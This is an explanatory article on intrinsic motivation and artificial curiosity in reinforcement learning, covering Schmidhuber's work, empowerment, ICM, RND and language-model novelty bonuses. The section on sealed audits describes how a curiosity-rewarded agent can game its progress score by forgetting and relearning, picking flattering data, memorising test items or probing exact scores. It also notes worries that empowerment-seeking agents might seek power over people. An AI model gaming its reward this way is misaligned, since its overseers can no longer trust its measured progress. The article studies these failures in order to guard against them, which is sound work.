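# Intrinsic motivation and artificial curiosity in AI since 1991

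## Intrinsic reward and Schmidhuber's first curious agents

Artificial curiosity means rewarding a learning machine for something it computes from its own experience, such as surprise, learning, novelty or control, and not only for success at a task a person has set. Researchers also call it intrinsic motivation, a term they took from psychology, where it means doing something because it is interesting or enjoyable in itself.

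Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist then at the Technical University of Munich, developed an early form of intrinsic reward for neural networks. *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers* (Schmidhuber, 1991) proposed rewarding a machine whenever its predictions failed. A follow-up, *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991), proposed rewarding it when its predictions improved. The two rewards lead a machine to behave very differently, and researchers have argued ever since about what a curiosity reward should measure.

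### Reward from outside and from within

Both papers rest on reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning by trial and error. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, describes the standard set-up. An agent senses the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. Its policy is the rule that links states to actions, and learning changes the policy to make actions that led to more reward more likely. The agent maximises the total future reward it expects, usually with later rewards counting for less: r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on, where γ is between 0 and 1.

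A reward of zero adds nothing to that sum, and in many tasks almost every reward is zero because the agent scores only after a long run of correct actions. If a lock opens only after twenty correct choices between two buttons, an agent that presses at random opens it about once in a million attempts. Until then every attempt ends with the same total, so the algorithm has no basis for changing the policy. Barto describes methods that reduce the problem by learning to predict future reward and treating a rise in the prediction as a reward. These methods help only after the agent has received some reward, because until then they have nothing to predict.

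Curiosity fills the gap with a second source of reward. An extrinsic reward is a number that the environment or the designer gives the agent for success at a task. An intrinsic reward is a number that the agent computes from its own experience. The usual way to combine them is a weighted sum:

total reward = extrinsic reward + β × intrinsic reward

The weight β sets how much curiosity contributes to the total reward. When β is zero, the agent is an ordinary reinforcement learner, and when the extrinsic reward is zero everywhere, curiosity alone drives it. The learning algorithm does not need to change, because it uses only the sum of the two rewards. Barto adds that the two kinds of reward are hard to distinguish formally, because in an animal even the reward signal for food arises inside the nervous system.

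Schmidhuber (2010) concedes in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)* that one can always design an environment in which adding a curiosity reward makes an agent perform worse.

The idea had precursors in psychology and early AI. The psychologist Daniel Berlyne argued from the 1950s on that novelty, surprise and complexity motivate animals directly, and that moderate novelty attracts them most. Douglas Lenat's program AM (1976) searched for new mathematical concepts using hand-written rules for what counted as interesting.

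### Paying for prediction error

Schmidhuber built his first curious agent on a control system that he had already published. Schmidhuber (1990), in *Learning Algorithms for Networks with Internal and External Feedback*, joined two recurrent neural networks, meaning networks whose internal activity carries over from one moment to the next and so serves as a short-term memory. One is the world model, the part of an agent that predicts what it will observe after each action. The other is the controller, which chooses the actions. Some of the controller's inputs signal pain or reward, and each of these has a fixed desired value; for pain it is zero. The two networks can learn side by side, in a cycle that repeats at every time step:

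1. The controller computes an action from its current inputs and its memory of earlier ones.
2. The action changes the environment, and new observations arrive.
3. The world model predicts those observations, including pain and reward, without having seen them.
4. The algorithm compares prediction with observation. The gap is the prediction error, and the algorithm adjusts the world model's connections to shrink it.
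5. The algorithm then works backwards through the world model to find how the controller's outputs affected pain and reward, and adjusts the controller to bring both closer to their desired values.

Schmidhuber noted that a poor world model can cause the controller to perform "the same silly actions all the time". The model then gets no data on the effects of other actions, so it never improves. Random variation in the controller's outputs is one way to avoid this, and curiosity is a more directed way.

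The curious version adds another reward signal, which in the simplest case is proportional to the world model's current prediction error. The model learns to predict this signal along with everything else, so it comes to contain an estimate of its own error. The controller learns sequences of actions that lead to situations where the model is likely to be wrong, and these situations supply the data that the model lacks. As the model learns from them, its error falls and so does the reward. The controller then shifts to parts of the environment that the model still predicts badly. This shift, which Schmidhuber called boredom, results from the model's learning and needs no separate mechanism.

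The controller thus maximises the same error that the model minimises. In a later review, *Generative Adversarial Networks are Special Cases of Artificial Curiosity (1990)* (2019), Schmidhuber argued that generative adversarial networks, a well-known technique for generating realistic images, have the same structure. One network produces an image and the other guesses whether it belongs to a given collection. He also pointed out that chance can contribute to the error when a curious agent explores the world, but not in the image task, where the right answer for any given image never varies.

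### Why noise defeats it

Rewarding an agent for prediction error makes sense only if error is a sign that something remains to be learned. Schmidhuber (2005), in *Self-Motivated Development Through Rewards for Predictor Errors / Improvements*, admitted that his first system had assumed this "implicitly and optimistically". The assumption fails when the agent watches a television showing white noise. Each frame is independent of the last, so the model's error stays high however long the agent watches. Boredom depended on the error falling, so the agent keeps receiving reward and has no reason to leave. Researchers now call this the noisy-TV problem, and they also had to take it into account when designing later error-based systems such as ICM and RND.

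Things that follow strict rules can also cause lasting prediction error if the world model is too weak to learn those rules. A short program can generate all the digits of π, an example Schmidhuber uses in another context, but a learner that only gathers statistics on recent digits predicts them no better than by guessing. Its error persists, just as it would with a noisy television.

A small calculation with invented figures shows how much the two rewards can differ. An agent can watch either tosses of a fair coin or a pattern that its model can learn. It measures its prediction error in bits, where one bit is the information in one toss of the coin.

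| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Total error | Total fall in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Learnable pattern | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 1.875 | 0.875 |

An agent rewarded for its prediction error receives 4 from the coin and 1.875 from the pattern, so it watches the coin. After a hundred steps, the coin has given a total reward of 100, while the pattern's total never exceeds 2 if its error keeps halving. If the agent is instead rewarded for the fall in error, it receives nothing from the coin and 0.5, then 0.25, then 0.125 from the pattern. These add up to 0.875, the difference between the first error and the last. The total can never exceed the model's initial error, so the pattern also stops giving reward once the model has learned it.

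### Paying for improvement

In *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, Schmidhuber turned to learning progress, the fall in prediction error that results from learning. He wanted an agent to spend little time on parts of the world that its model already predicted well or could not be expected to predict better, and to take up easy things before hard ones. Rewarding prediction error does not reliably achieve any of these aims, because the reward is highest where the model is worst, whether or not the model can improve.

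The new system has four networks. The world model predicts how the environment will react to an action, and a confidence network estimates how reliable that prediction is. In the experiment, the confidence network learned to predict the size of the model's error. The controller proposes actions, and an evaluator estimates the long-run reward from taking a given action in a given state. The evaluator learns by Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989.

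At each time step the controller usually supplies the action, but the program occasionally picks one at random. The world model makes its prediction, the environment reacts, and both the model and the confidence network learn from the outcome. The program then feeds the same situation to the confidence network again and compares the new estimate with the old one. If the expected error has dropped from 0.8 to 0.7, say, the intrinsic reward is 0.1. If it has risen, the reward is negative. Schmidhuber added the intrinsic reward to any extrinsic reward without a weight, which amounts to setting β at 1. Q-learning moves the evaluator's estimate for that state and action towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the next state. Finally, the controller learns to produce the action with the highest estimate from the updated evaluator.

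Because the calculation includes the value of the next state, rewards propagate back along the path that led to them. An agent can therefore learn to cross an area where it has nothing to learn to reach one where it can learn a lot. It can also learn to expect progress in places it has never visited. Schmidhuber gives the example of a world of red and blue boxes, in which each red box holds a new pattern that is easy to learn and each blue box holds white noise. The agent needs only the simple policy of opening the next red box.

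Noise stops producing reward because the confidence network settles on a high but steady estimate of the error. Single observations still move the estimate slightly up or down, but these changes cancel over time. Schmidhuber also described a variant that makes the cancellation explicit. It replaces the confidence network with one that predicts how learning will change the world model's output, and the reward is the size of the predicted change. With a fair coin, heads moves the model's forecast one way and tails moves it back, so the expected change and the reward are both zero. A dark room also gives no reward, because the model's forecast is already right. Rewarding situations lie between these extremes, roughly where Berlyne had placed the most attractive level of novelty.

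However, the confidence network measures the world model's improvement only indirectly. Its estimate can change because the world model has improved or because the estimate was wrong to begin with. If the network's initial confidence in the world model's predictions about some patch of noise is too low, the agent receives a reward as the estimate is corrected, even though the world model has learned nothing. This reward ends once the estimate is accurate, so the noise delays the agent only temporarily.

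### The experiment and its limits

Reiner Wahnsiedler ran the test that Schmidhuber reported. The agent moved around a two-dimensional world with 100 states, where some of the environment's reactions were random and others followed fixed rules. Its world model had to predict these reactions. For comparison, a second system trained the same kind of model by random search. Schmidhuber scored both on the squared error of their predictions for the rule-bound reactions only, since the random ones can't be predicted. The curious agent's error fell up to ten times faster. It soon found the states where its model could improve and concentrated on them, while random search kept returning to states where its model could learn nothing more.

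The experiment was very small, with only a hundred states, and "up to ten times" describes the best case. The conference paper doesn't report the number of runs or the spread of results, and refers readers to a technical report for details. A more important limitation is that Schmidhuber compared the agent with random search and not with his own earlier system. The result therefore shows that an agent can seek learning progress successfully amid noise, but not how much better it does than an agent that seeks error. The test also had no extrinsic task, and Schmidhuber later called the setting a "toy world". He also noted a step backwards in the design. The form of Q-learning he used assumes that the current observation contains everything the agent needs to know, whereas the recurrent networks of the first system had memory. By 2010 nobody had combined that memory with the better reward, which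 was based on learning progress.

Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and colleagues, who built robots that seek learning progress, made the sharpest criticism of how the 1991 system measured progress. They objected that comparing the learner just before and just after a single experience is easily distorted by chance fluctuations, and that it works only for machines that learn slowly. Schmidhuber replied that he had designed the system to handle such fluctuations, which cancel out over many visits.

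Whether they do depends on the details. In cybertronai's *curiosity-three-regions*, a modern reconstruction with a much simpler agent, the program chooses 5,000 times between an easy region, a region of pure noise and a large region that takes long to learn. In the run that the page describes most fully, the agent spent 43% of its time on the learnable region, 33% on the noise and 24% on the easy region. The agent spent the most time on the learnable region in all ten runs, as the theory predicts. But an agent choosing at random would also spend a third of its time on the noise. The noise stays attractive because the program counts every fall in average error as progress and treats every rise as zero, so random fluctuations keep producing small rewards. Schmidhuber's 1991 rule avoids this particular problem by subtracting the rises, but it relies on many visits for the fluctuations to average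 out.

Schmidhuber later proposed a stricter test that compares the old and improved models on everything the agent has observed so far. This test is the basis of compression progress, the version of his theory set out in *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention* (2007). Chance affects the result much less because both models are tested on the same data. However, each comparison takes more computation as the agent's history grows, and the working systems that Schmidhuber reviewed in 2010 had all used only part of that history.

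## Rewarding learning or control: compression progress, developmental robots and empowerment

Compression progress rewards an agent for finding a shorter description of what it has already observed. If h is the agent's whole history, the reward for improving its model is

compression progress = L(old model, h) − L(new model, h)

where L is the number of bits needed to record the history with the model's help. Recording an event takes −log₂ p bits if the model gave that event probability p, so better predictions make shorter records.

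Suppose an agent has watched a lamp that follows a rule for 1,000 time steps. Before the agent learns the rule, its model gives "on" and "off" equal odds, so encoding the history takes 1 bit per step, or 1,000 bits in total. After some learning, the model gives the correct state a probability of 0.9 at each step. Encoding the same history now takes about 152 bits, and the agent's reward is the saving of about 848 bits. If the lamp had flickered at random, a new model that gave "on" a probability of 0.9 at every step would need about 1,737 bits, and the reward would be about −737. A full calculation also counts the length of the model itself, since otherwise a model could shorten the record by storing it.

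Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, argued that rewarding compression progress explains much of science, art and humour. Newton's short law of gravity shortens the description of countless falling objects, and Einstein's theory saved more bits by explaining deviations from Newton's predictions. Schmidhuber calls something beautiful to an observer who can describe it briefly, and interesting while that description is still getting shorter. A face close to the average of those an observer has seen takes few bits to encode, so the observer should find it beautiful but may soon find it dull. On this view, artists and comedians produce patterns that their audience has not yet learned but can learn quickly.

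The examples from science are the most convincing, because physicists look for short laws that cover many observations. The claims about art and humour are much harder to test. To measure the compression progress in a joke, a researcher would have to know how a listener's brain encodes the story before and after the punchline. Schmidhuber also excludes beauty that comes from other rewards, such as the beauty of a song that recalls a first kiss, and this exclusion makes the theory harder to refute.

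Schmidhuber's case for building the reward into machines doesn't depend on those claims. A sufficiently general learner would discover that understanding the world helps it earn extrinsic reward, but this could take an enormous amount of computation. He therefore proposed building in curiosity from the start. He assumed that a better explanation of the past can only help with future tasks, and he set aside cases in which exploring does harm.

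### A robot that chose its own lessons

A robot needs a cheaper measure than re-encoding its whole history, but simply tracking its latest errors would mislead it. When a robot turns from a hard task to an easy one, its prediction error falls even though it has learned nothing. Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, avoided this with a system called Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity, which compares errors only among similar situations:

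1. The robot stores each experience as a set of sensor readings, an action and the result.
2. The program sorts these experiences into regions. When a region holds enough of them, the program splits it in two, choosing the cut that makes the results within each part most alike.
3. Each region has its own predictor, and the program keeps a record of that predictor's errors.
4. Learning progress in a region is the average error over an earlier period minus the average over a recent one.
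5. The robot usually takes an action from the region with the most progress, and occasionally acts at random.

If the average error has stayed at 0.9 in one region and 0.1 in another, and has dropped from 0.6 to 0.4 in a third, the robot practises in the third.

The team tested the system on a robot dog that sat on a baby's play mat among toys. The robot could turn its head, bite, and hit things with a paw. At first its movements were random. It then concentrated on one kind of action at a time, with little regard to where the toys were. Later it matched actions to objects, biting the toy it could bite and hitting the one it could knock. Oudeyer, Kaplan and colleagues stress in *The Playground Experiment* that nobody had programmed this sequence. *Self-organization of early vocal development in infants and machines*, a later paper on how infants learn to make speech sounds, describes the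 same general progression from easy to more complex skills. It uses the team's term "progress niches" for the activities that offer the most learning at a given moment.

The strongest practical argument for rewarding learning is that the agent gets a curriculum nobody has to write, and moves on when it has finished a lesson or the lesson turns out to be one it can't learn. The play mat was a favourable test, however, because the designers had chosen a handful of actions and simple sensors, and those choices helped determine which skills were easy and which came later.

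### Surprise is information gain plus noise

Learning progress measures learning by its effect on predictions. Information gain measures it directly, as the amount by which an observation reduces the agent's uncertainty about how its environment works. Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, treat it as the ideal curiosity reward and prove how it relates to surprise. For an agent that updates its beliefs correctly by the rules of probability,

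expected surprise = information gain + noise

The surprise of an observation is −log₂ of the probability the agent gave it. Noise is the uncertainty about the next observation that would remain if the agent knew the environment's rules perfectly. Information gain is defined as the agent's uncertainty about the next observation minus the noise.

The two parts can vary while their sum stays the same. For example, suppose the agent believes that each of three lamps is equally likely to show red or green. Its expected surprise is then 1 bit for every lamp.

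| What the agent knows about the lamp | Expected surprise | Information gain | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| It always shows the same colour, but the agent doesn't know which | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| It shows one colour 90% of the time, but the agent doesn't know which | 1 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| It picks a colour at random each time | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In a world without noise the last column is zero, and seeking surprise is then the same as seeking information.

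Information gain is hard to compute because the agent must keep track of every set of rules its environment might follow. Learning progress is easier to compute, but the usual method retrains the world model repeatedly as the agent explores. Elmoznino and colleagues asked whether a frozen sequence model could be used instead. Such a model, of the general kind behind chatbots, can adapt without changing its weights. Its predictions about a new environment improve as its input fills with observations from it. Researchers call this in-context learning.

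In general, a frozen model's predictions are not enough to compute information gain or learning progress exactly. Elmoznino and colleagues prove that for any reward computed from a finite number of these predictions, there is some environment in which the reward's average value differs from the information gain. Schmidhuber's learning progress faces a more basic obstacle because it requires the model to predict the latest event again after seeing it. A sequence model can only predict what comes next, and by then the agent is in a different state.

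The best substitute they found leaves out one observation and measures how much worse the model predicts everything that follows. This works imperfectly when each state depends on the last. For example, a robot might slip at random in a corridor whose rules the model has already learned. Its current position still helps to predict its next one, so leaving out that position makes the predictions worse, and the robot gets a reward as if the model had learned something.

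The problem disappears when each outcome depends only on the action and the hidden rules, as in a series of separate laboratory trials. The program can then compute learning progress by adding the same action to the sequence again and reading the model's new prediction. On average, learning progress is never below the information gain. The reward based on hiding an observation is never above the information gain, because later observations may reveal the same fact, but it approaches the information gain as the series of trials gets longer.

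The experiments covered three problems of this easier kind: estimating an unknown function, breaking a code in the game Mastermind, and discovering the rules by which potions transform stones. In the noisy version of each, agents that sought surprise did worse than agents that acted at random, while agents given either learning reward did well. Without noise, seeking surprise was competitive in Mastermind and the potion problem, as the equation predicts. No experiment tested the harder case, in which each state depends on the last. Elmoznino and colleagues add that large models trained on broad data often give poorly calibrated probabilities, and that a model trained on random exploration may predict badly once a curious agent chooses the data. Both problems make it hard to use an ordinary language model to compute the reward.

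### Scoring progress on a hidden test

An agent that earns reward for learning also has an incentive to make its learning look better than it is. Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, ask when this is possible. Their title refers to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its target once someone optimises it. Their solution is to score the model on a fixed test that the agent can neither see nor change. If E₀ is the model's loss on that test at the start and E₁, E₂ and so on are its losses after each round of learning, the rewards are the successive drops:

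(E₀ − E₁) + (E₁ − E₂) + … + (E_T₋₁ − E_T) = E₀ − E_T

In the sum of rewards, the intermediate terms cancel, so the agent's total reward equals the model's net improvement from start to finish, whatever the agent does along the way. Noise therefore yields no further reward once the model has learned its probabilities.

A real test has a limited number of questions, so its score can differ from the true loss. If the difference is at most Δ for every model the agent could reach, the total reward exceeds real improvement by at most 2Δ, because the first and last scores can each be off by Δ. This limit doesn't grow with the number of rounds. Halving Δ takes about four times as many questions, and the paper's measurements came close to that rate.

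Mittal and Gupta also show how the guarantee fails:

- If the program ignores losses that rise, a model can forget and relearn the same thing for repeated rewards. In one test this produced a total reward of 1.417 while the model became slightly worse.
- If the program scores the model on data the agent has chosen, the agent can pick data that flatters it. Apparent progress was then about 40 times the progress on the hidden test.
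- If the model trains on the test questions, it can memorise them. With 24 questions, the apparent gain was 2.39 while performance on new questions fell by 1.50.
- If the agent sees its exact score often enough, it can work out how to raise the score without improving. An attacker with 8,000 tries at a 200-question test beat the permitted error in all 20 runs. Rounding the scores or drawing a fresh sample of questions stopped the attack.

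The original form of compression progress is vulnerable to the second of these failures because it scores a model on a history produced by the agent's own choices.

Mittal and Gupta compared rewards by training a model on 24 kinds of learnable grid puzzle mixed with 8 kinds of pure noise. The same program chose what to practise next each time, guided by a different reward. RND and ICM are two widely used curiosity methods based on prediction error.

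| Reward or rule for choosing | Accuracy | Share of practice spent on noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learnable puzzles only (ideal) | 0.391 | 0% |
| Progress on the hidden test | 0.387 | 21.9% |
| Uniform sampling | 0.376 | 25.0% |
| RND | 0.371 | 25.1% |
| ICM | 0.347 | 17.9% |
| Prediction error | 0.338 | 50.4% |

Mittal and Gupta acknowledge that rewarding progress on the hidden test beat the other practical methods only narrowly. A much larger lead wasn't possible, because choosing uniformly at random already came within 0.015 of the ideal. The other three curiosity rewards all did worse than random choice. ICM spent the least practice on noise but still came second to last, which shows that an agent must also choose well among the things it can learn.

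The winning method had an advantage over the others because its reward came from a test that the researchers had drawn from the same puzzles they used to judge final accuracy. An agent that computes its reward only from its own experience has no such test. A designer would struggle to write one for an open-ended world, because it would have to cover things nobody has yet discovered.

### Paying for control

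A reward for learning runs out once there is nothing left to learn, and it values facts the agent can never use as highly as facts it can act on. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a different basis for intrinsic reward in 2005. Their measure, empowerment, is the most information an agent's actions can carry about what it will observe next:

E(s) = max over p(a) of I(S′; A | s)

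Here s is the current state, A is the action and S′ is the next state. The mutual information I is the average number of bits an observer learns about the action from seeing only S′. The maximum is taken over all probability distributions p(a) over the actions, so empowerment measures what the agent could do from a state, regardless of what it actually does.

Suppose an agent on a grid can move up, down, left or right. In an open cell, each action leads to a different place, so the outcome identifies the action. Empowerment is then log₂ 4 = 2 bits, reached when the four actions are equally likely. In a corner, walls block two of the moves and leave the agent where it is. Only three outcomes are possible, so empowerment is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. The agent reaches that figure by making the three outcomes equally likely; if it chose evenly among the four actions, the outcome would carry only 1.5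 bits of information about the action. If every move sends the agent in a random direction regardless of the action, the outcome carries no information about the action and empowerment is zero.

That last case shows how control differs from surprise, because surprise would be highest there. An agent that seeks empowerment gets no reward from a noisy television, even if it has a remote control, as long as the buttons don't affect what appears.

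Empowerment also depends on how far ahead the agent looks. Two moves from an open cell can end in nine places, which gives an empowerment of log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits, while two moves from a corner can end in six, which gives about 2.58 bits. The number of action sequences grows quickly, to more than a million for ten moves, and this is a large part of why empowerment takes so much computation. The agent also needs a reliable model of what its actions do to calculate empowerment, so control cannot fully replace learning. A state with many options keeps its value however familiar it becomes, so an agent that seeks only empowerment may settle there and stop exploring. Critics also worry that such an agent would seek power over people.

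### Children, adults and agents in one game

Some evidence suggests that people value control when they explore. In *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration*, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2026) cite earlier work in which adults playing an alchemy game preferred to create elements that made more reactions possible. Their own study compares people and AI agents in Crafter, a simpler game similar to Minecraft. Players gather food and materials, make tools and fight monsters. Some discoveries depend on others; for example, a player needs wood to make a pickaxe and a pickaxe to mine coal.

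The study covers 26 children aged 8 to 12 and 24 adults, who played for up to 20 minutes with no stated goal and no visible score. The agents were reinforcement learners. One type received a reward for visiting varied states, another (NovelD) for reaching the edge of familiar territory, and a third received an extrinsic reward for the game's achievements. Each of these agents trained for a million time steps. A fourth type acted at random.

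Adults explored further than both kinds of curious agent on all five of the study's scores. Children did about as well as NovelD, except that they covered more of the map. *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (2025), an earlier version of the study, adds that agents needed more than 100 times as many interactions as people to reach similar performance. However, people could draw on a lifetime's experience, such as knowing what trees and axes are for, while the agents started from nothing.

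Lidayan and colleagues then scored each player's behaviour on three possible motives. Entropy is high when a player spreads their time over many different states. Information gain is high when a player tries actions they have seldom tried in that state. Empowerment is high when a player has found states in which different actions have different, predictable effects. In adults, all three rose with progress in the game. In children, entropy and empowerment also rose with progress, but information gain was only weakly linked to it. The researchers suggest that children tried many actions that had no effect, and so gained information without making progress.

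These correlations do not show that people seek control. The study adds up empowerment over all the states a player has experienced, so players who reach more states will tend to have higher totals, whatever drew them there. Making a tool also gives a player new things to do, so progress may raise empowerment rather than result from it. NovelD, for example, ended with more empowerment than the children, although nobody had rewarded it for control.

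The weak result for information gain is also only limited evidence against rewarding learning. The study estimated the gain by counting how often a player had tried each action in each state, with each repeat adding less. It didn't measure whether the player's understanding had improved, and it didn't test learning progress.

What players say to themselves may also influence their exploration. In a smaller analysis of ten children who talked enough to include, those who more often stated a goal, such as "I need meat!", made more progress, with a correlation of 0.8. Lidayan and colleagues treat this as preliminary because the sample is tiny and keen explorers may talk more about their goals.

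Entropy rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment kept rising throughout play, so Lidayan and colleagues propose that agents might combine the two by seeking variety early on and control later. They did not train an agent on empowerment because calculating it at that scale required too much computation, so the proposal remains untested in Crafter.

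## Rewarding novelty: visit counts, ICM, RND and their use in language models

Information gain and empowerment both take a lot of computation, so many engineers use a novelty bonus, which takes less. This is an intrinsic reward that is high for unfamiliar situations and shrinks as they become familiar. It doesn't measure whether the agent has learned anything or gained any control. The practical argument for it is that an agent that keeps visiting unfamiliar places should sooner or later come across some extrinsic reward, and ordinary reinforcement learning can then take over.

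### Counting visits

The simplest novelty bonus depends on how often the agent has visited a state:

bonus = β/√N

Here N is the number of visits and β sets the size of the bonus. The bonus is β on the first visit, β/2 on the fourth and β/10 on the hundredth. When an agent estimates an average from N samples, its uncertainty shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so the bonus tracks how much the agent still has to learn about the state. In small worlds, this makes it possible to prove that the agent will come close to the best possible behaviour. A bonus of β/N fades too quickly to give the same guarantee. Over a hundred visits it adds up to about 5β, compared with about 19β for β/√N.

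Plain counting fails in a video game, where the agent may never see exactly the same screen twice. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, extended it with a model that gives every possible screen a probability, based on the screens seen so far. Let ρ be the probability of a screen before the agent sees it and ρ′ the probability just afterwards. If the model were simply counting, these would be N/n and (N + 1)/(n + 1), where n is the total number of screens seen. Solving for N gives the pseudo-count:

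N = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

A screen seen 4 times in 20 has ρ = 4/20 and ρ′ = 5/21, and the formula returns 4. For a new screen that resembles familiar ones, the model might raise the probability from 0.0010 to 0.0014, which gives a pseudo-count of about 2.5 rather than 0. A larger increase would give a lower pseudo-count and a higher bonus.

Bellemare and colleagues also linked novelty to learning by proving that, for a broad class of models, the information gained from a screen is at most 1/√N, where N is the pseudo-count. A bonus of that size should therefore make an agent explore at least as much as a reward for information gain would. However, the information in this proof is about which screens tend to appear, and an agent can know that well without knowing what its actions do.

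### ICM and the remote control

Much of what changes on a screen has nothing to do with the player. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, kept prediction error as the reward but changed what the agent has to predict. Their Intrinsic Curiosity Module, or ICM, works as follows:

1. An encoder turns each screen into a list of numbers, called features.
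2. An inverse model takes the features of two successive screens and guesses which action the agent took between them. Training on this task makes the encoder keep whatever helps with the guess.
3. A forward model takes the current features and the action, and predicts the next features.
4. The error in that prediction sets the intrinsic reward.

Rain in the background doesn't help the inverse model predict the action. *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2022), an introduction to the field, explains that the encoder therefore isn't trained to represent the rain, and the agent gets no reward for failing to predict it.

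This protection fails if the agent can cause the noise. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Burda, Edwards and colleagues put a television in a virtual maze and gave the agent an extra action that changed the picture. The television drastically slowed learning, both with ICM's features and with features from a random network. A change of picture shows that the agent has taken the extra action, so training encourages ICM's encoder to represent the screen, but the agent can't predict which picture will come next.

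### RND: imitating a random network

In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) gave the agent a prediction task whose answers don't depend on chance. Their method, RND, uses a target network with random weights that never change, which turns each screen into a list of numbers. A second network, the predictor, learns to produce the same numbers from the screens the agent visits. The bonus is the squared difference between the two lists, which is usually large for unfamiliar screens because the predictor hasn't been trained on anything similar.

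The numbers are arbitrary, but the same screen always produces the same ones, so in principle the predictor can learn them all. A very good predictor might even copy the target on every screen, and the bonus would then vanish even for new ones. Burda and colleagues tested this with images of handwritten digits. They trained the predictor mostly on zeros and varied how many examples of another digit it saw. The more examples it saw, the lower its error was on new images of that digit, so the error did measure familiarity.

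RND can still reward an agent for watching a television that keeps showing new pictures, because each screen is unfamiliar even though the correct prediction for it is fixed. In Mittal and Gupta's puzzle comparison, RND avoided noise no better than random choice.

| Method | Noise it resists | Noise that can still attract the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Visit counts | Random events with few outcomes, such as a coin toss | Screens that never repeat |
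| ICM | Changes the agent can't affect | Random changes the agent can trigger |
| RND | Random changes between familiar screens | A steady supply of unfamiliar screens |

*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) reports that agents rewarded using visit counts reliably avoided noisy televisions in small grid worlds, where counting is feasible. *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (2018) instead treats an observation as new only if the agent would need several steps to reach it from places it remembers. Changing the channel with the remote control takes one step, so the next picture doesn't count as new.

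### Montezuma's Revenge and other Atari games

The Atari game Montezuma's Revenge became the best-known test of these methods. The player explores rooms full of traps, and rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. Most published agents before 2016 scored close to zero. Bellemare and colleagues trained an agent with pseudo-counts that learned to get through 15 of the first level's 24 rooms within 50 million frames. One run consistently scored 6,600 points by 100 million frames.

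RND explored more of the game. An agent that received only the novelty bonus consistently found more than half the rooms, and one run found 21. With the game's rewards added, the best version often found 22 rooms and occasionally finished the level. Burda and colleagues reported that RND was the first method to beat the average human score without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state.

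Part of the improvement came from how Burda and colleagues handled the end of a game. A player who dies while trying to reach a secret room loses little, because the room will still be there next time, so they let the agent count novelty it could find in later games. They counted points only within the current game, because otherwise the agent could have collected an easy reward, died on purpose and started again.

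The two systems also used different learning algorithms, and most of the RND experiments ran for almost 2 billion frames, about 20 times as many as the pseudo-count agent needed for its 6,600 points. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the gain came from the bonus.

In *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, Ali Taïga, Fedus, Bellemare and colleagues (2019) isolated the effect of the bonus by using the same learning algorithm, Rainbow, throughout. The newer bonuses brought no significant improvement on Montezuma's Revenge or on the wider set of seven hard-to-explore games. On easier games, bonuses sometimes did worse than a simple rule that occasionally picks a random action. A bonus might still help more with a different algorithm, such as the one used for RND, but the results undermine the idea that scores on one famous game prove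 a bonus is generally useful.

*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) had already noted that success in Montezuma's Revenge did not carry over to Pitfall!, where random play is more likely to lose points than gain them. Agent57, a DeepMind system from 2020, beat the standard human benchmark on all 57 games in the usual Atari set. It combined RND with a second bonus for states that were new within the current playthrough and a mechanism that adjusted how much the agent explored.

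More recent work has tried to fix problems with RND. According to *Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation* (2024), RND's bonuses are uneven at the start of training, when every state should be about equally new, and later don't match how often the agent has visited each state. The paper proposes replacing the single random target with a distribution of targets. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) takes a similar approach, but its analysis assumes that the targets for different states are independent, which may not hold for states that look alike.

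### Novelty bonuses for language models

Language models face a similar problem when they learn from a reward that arrives only after a complete answer. In their survey of such training, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe the usual set-up. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token (a word or part of a word), which the program then adds to the text. Only the model's choice of token involves chance, so there is no outside world to predict, and the obvious place to look for novelty is the model's own output.

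CDE, which Runpeng Dai and colleagues published in 2025, gives a language model a bonus for perplexity. Perplexity is high when the model gave a low probability to the text it produced. If it gave each token a probability of one tenth, for example, the perplexity is 10. The bonus favours answers the model seldom gives, which can stop training from settling too early on one approach. But nonsense can also have high perplexity, so training still needs a separate reward for correct answers.

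Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, argue that such methods make a model's output more varied without making it curious. Schmidhuber is a co-author, and their definition of curiosity follows his emphasis on improving a world model. They set out five conditions, the last of which applies only when nobody has told the agent what to investigate, and propose tests for the other four.

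| Condition | Proposed test |
|---|---|
| The agent predicts how its environment will respond to its actions | Ask for a prediction before each action and score it against the result |
| Its predictions improve because of what it observes | Compare it with an agent that hasn't seen the same observations |
| It chooses actions that it expects to improve its predictions | Offer equally useful actions and see whether it prefers the more informative one, and whether the preference disappears without the intrinsic reward |
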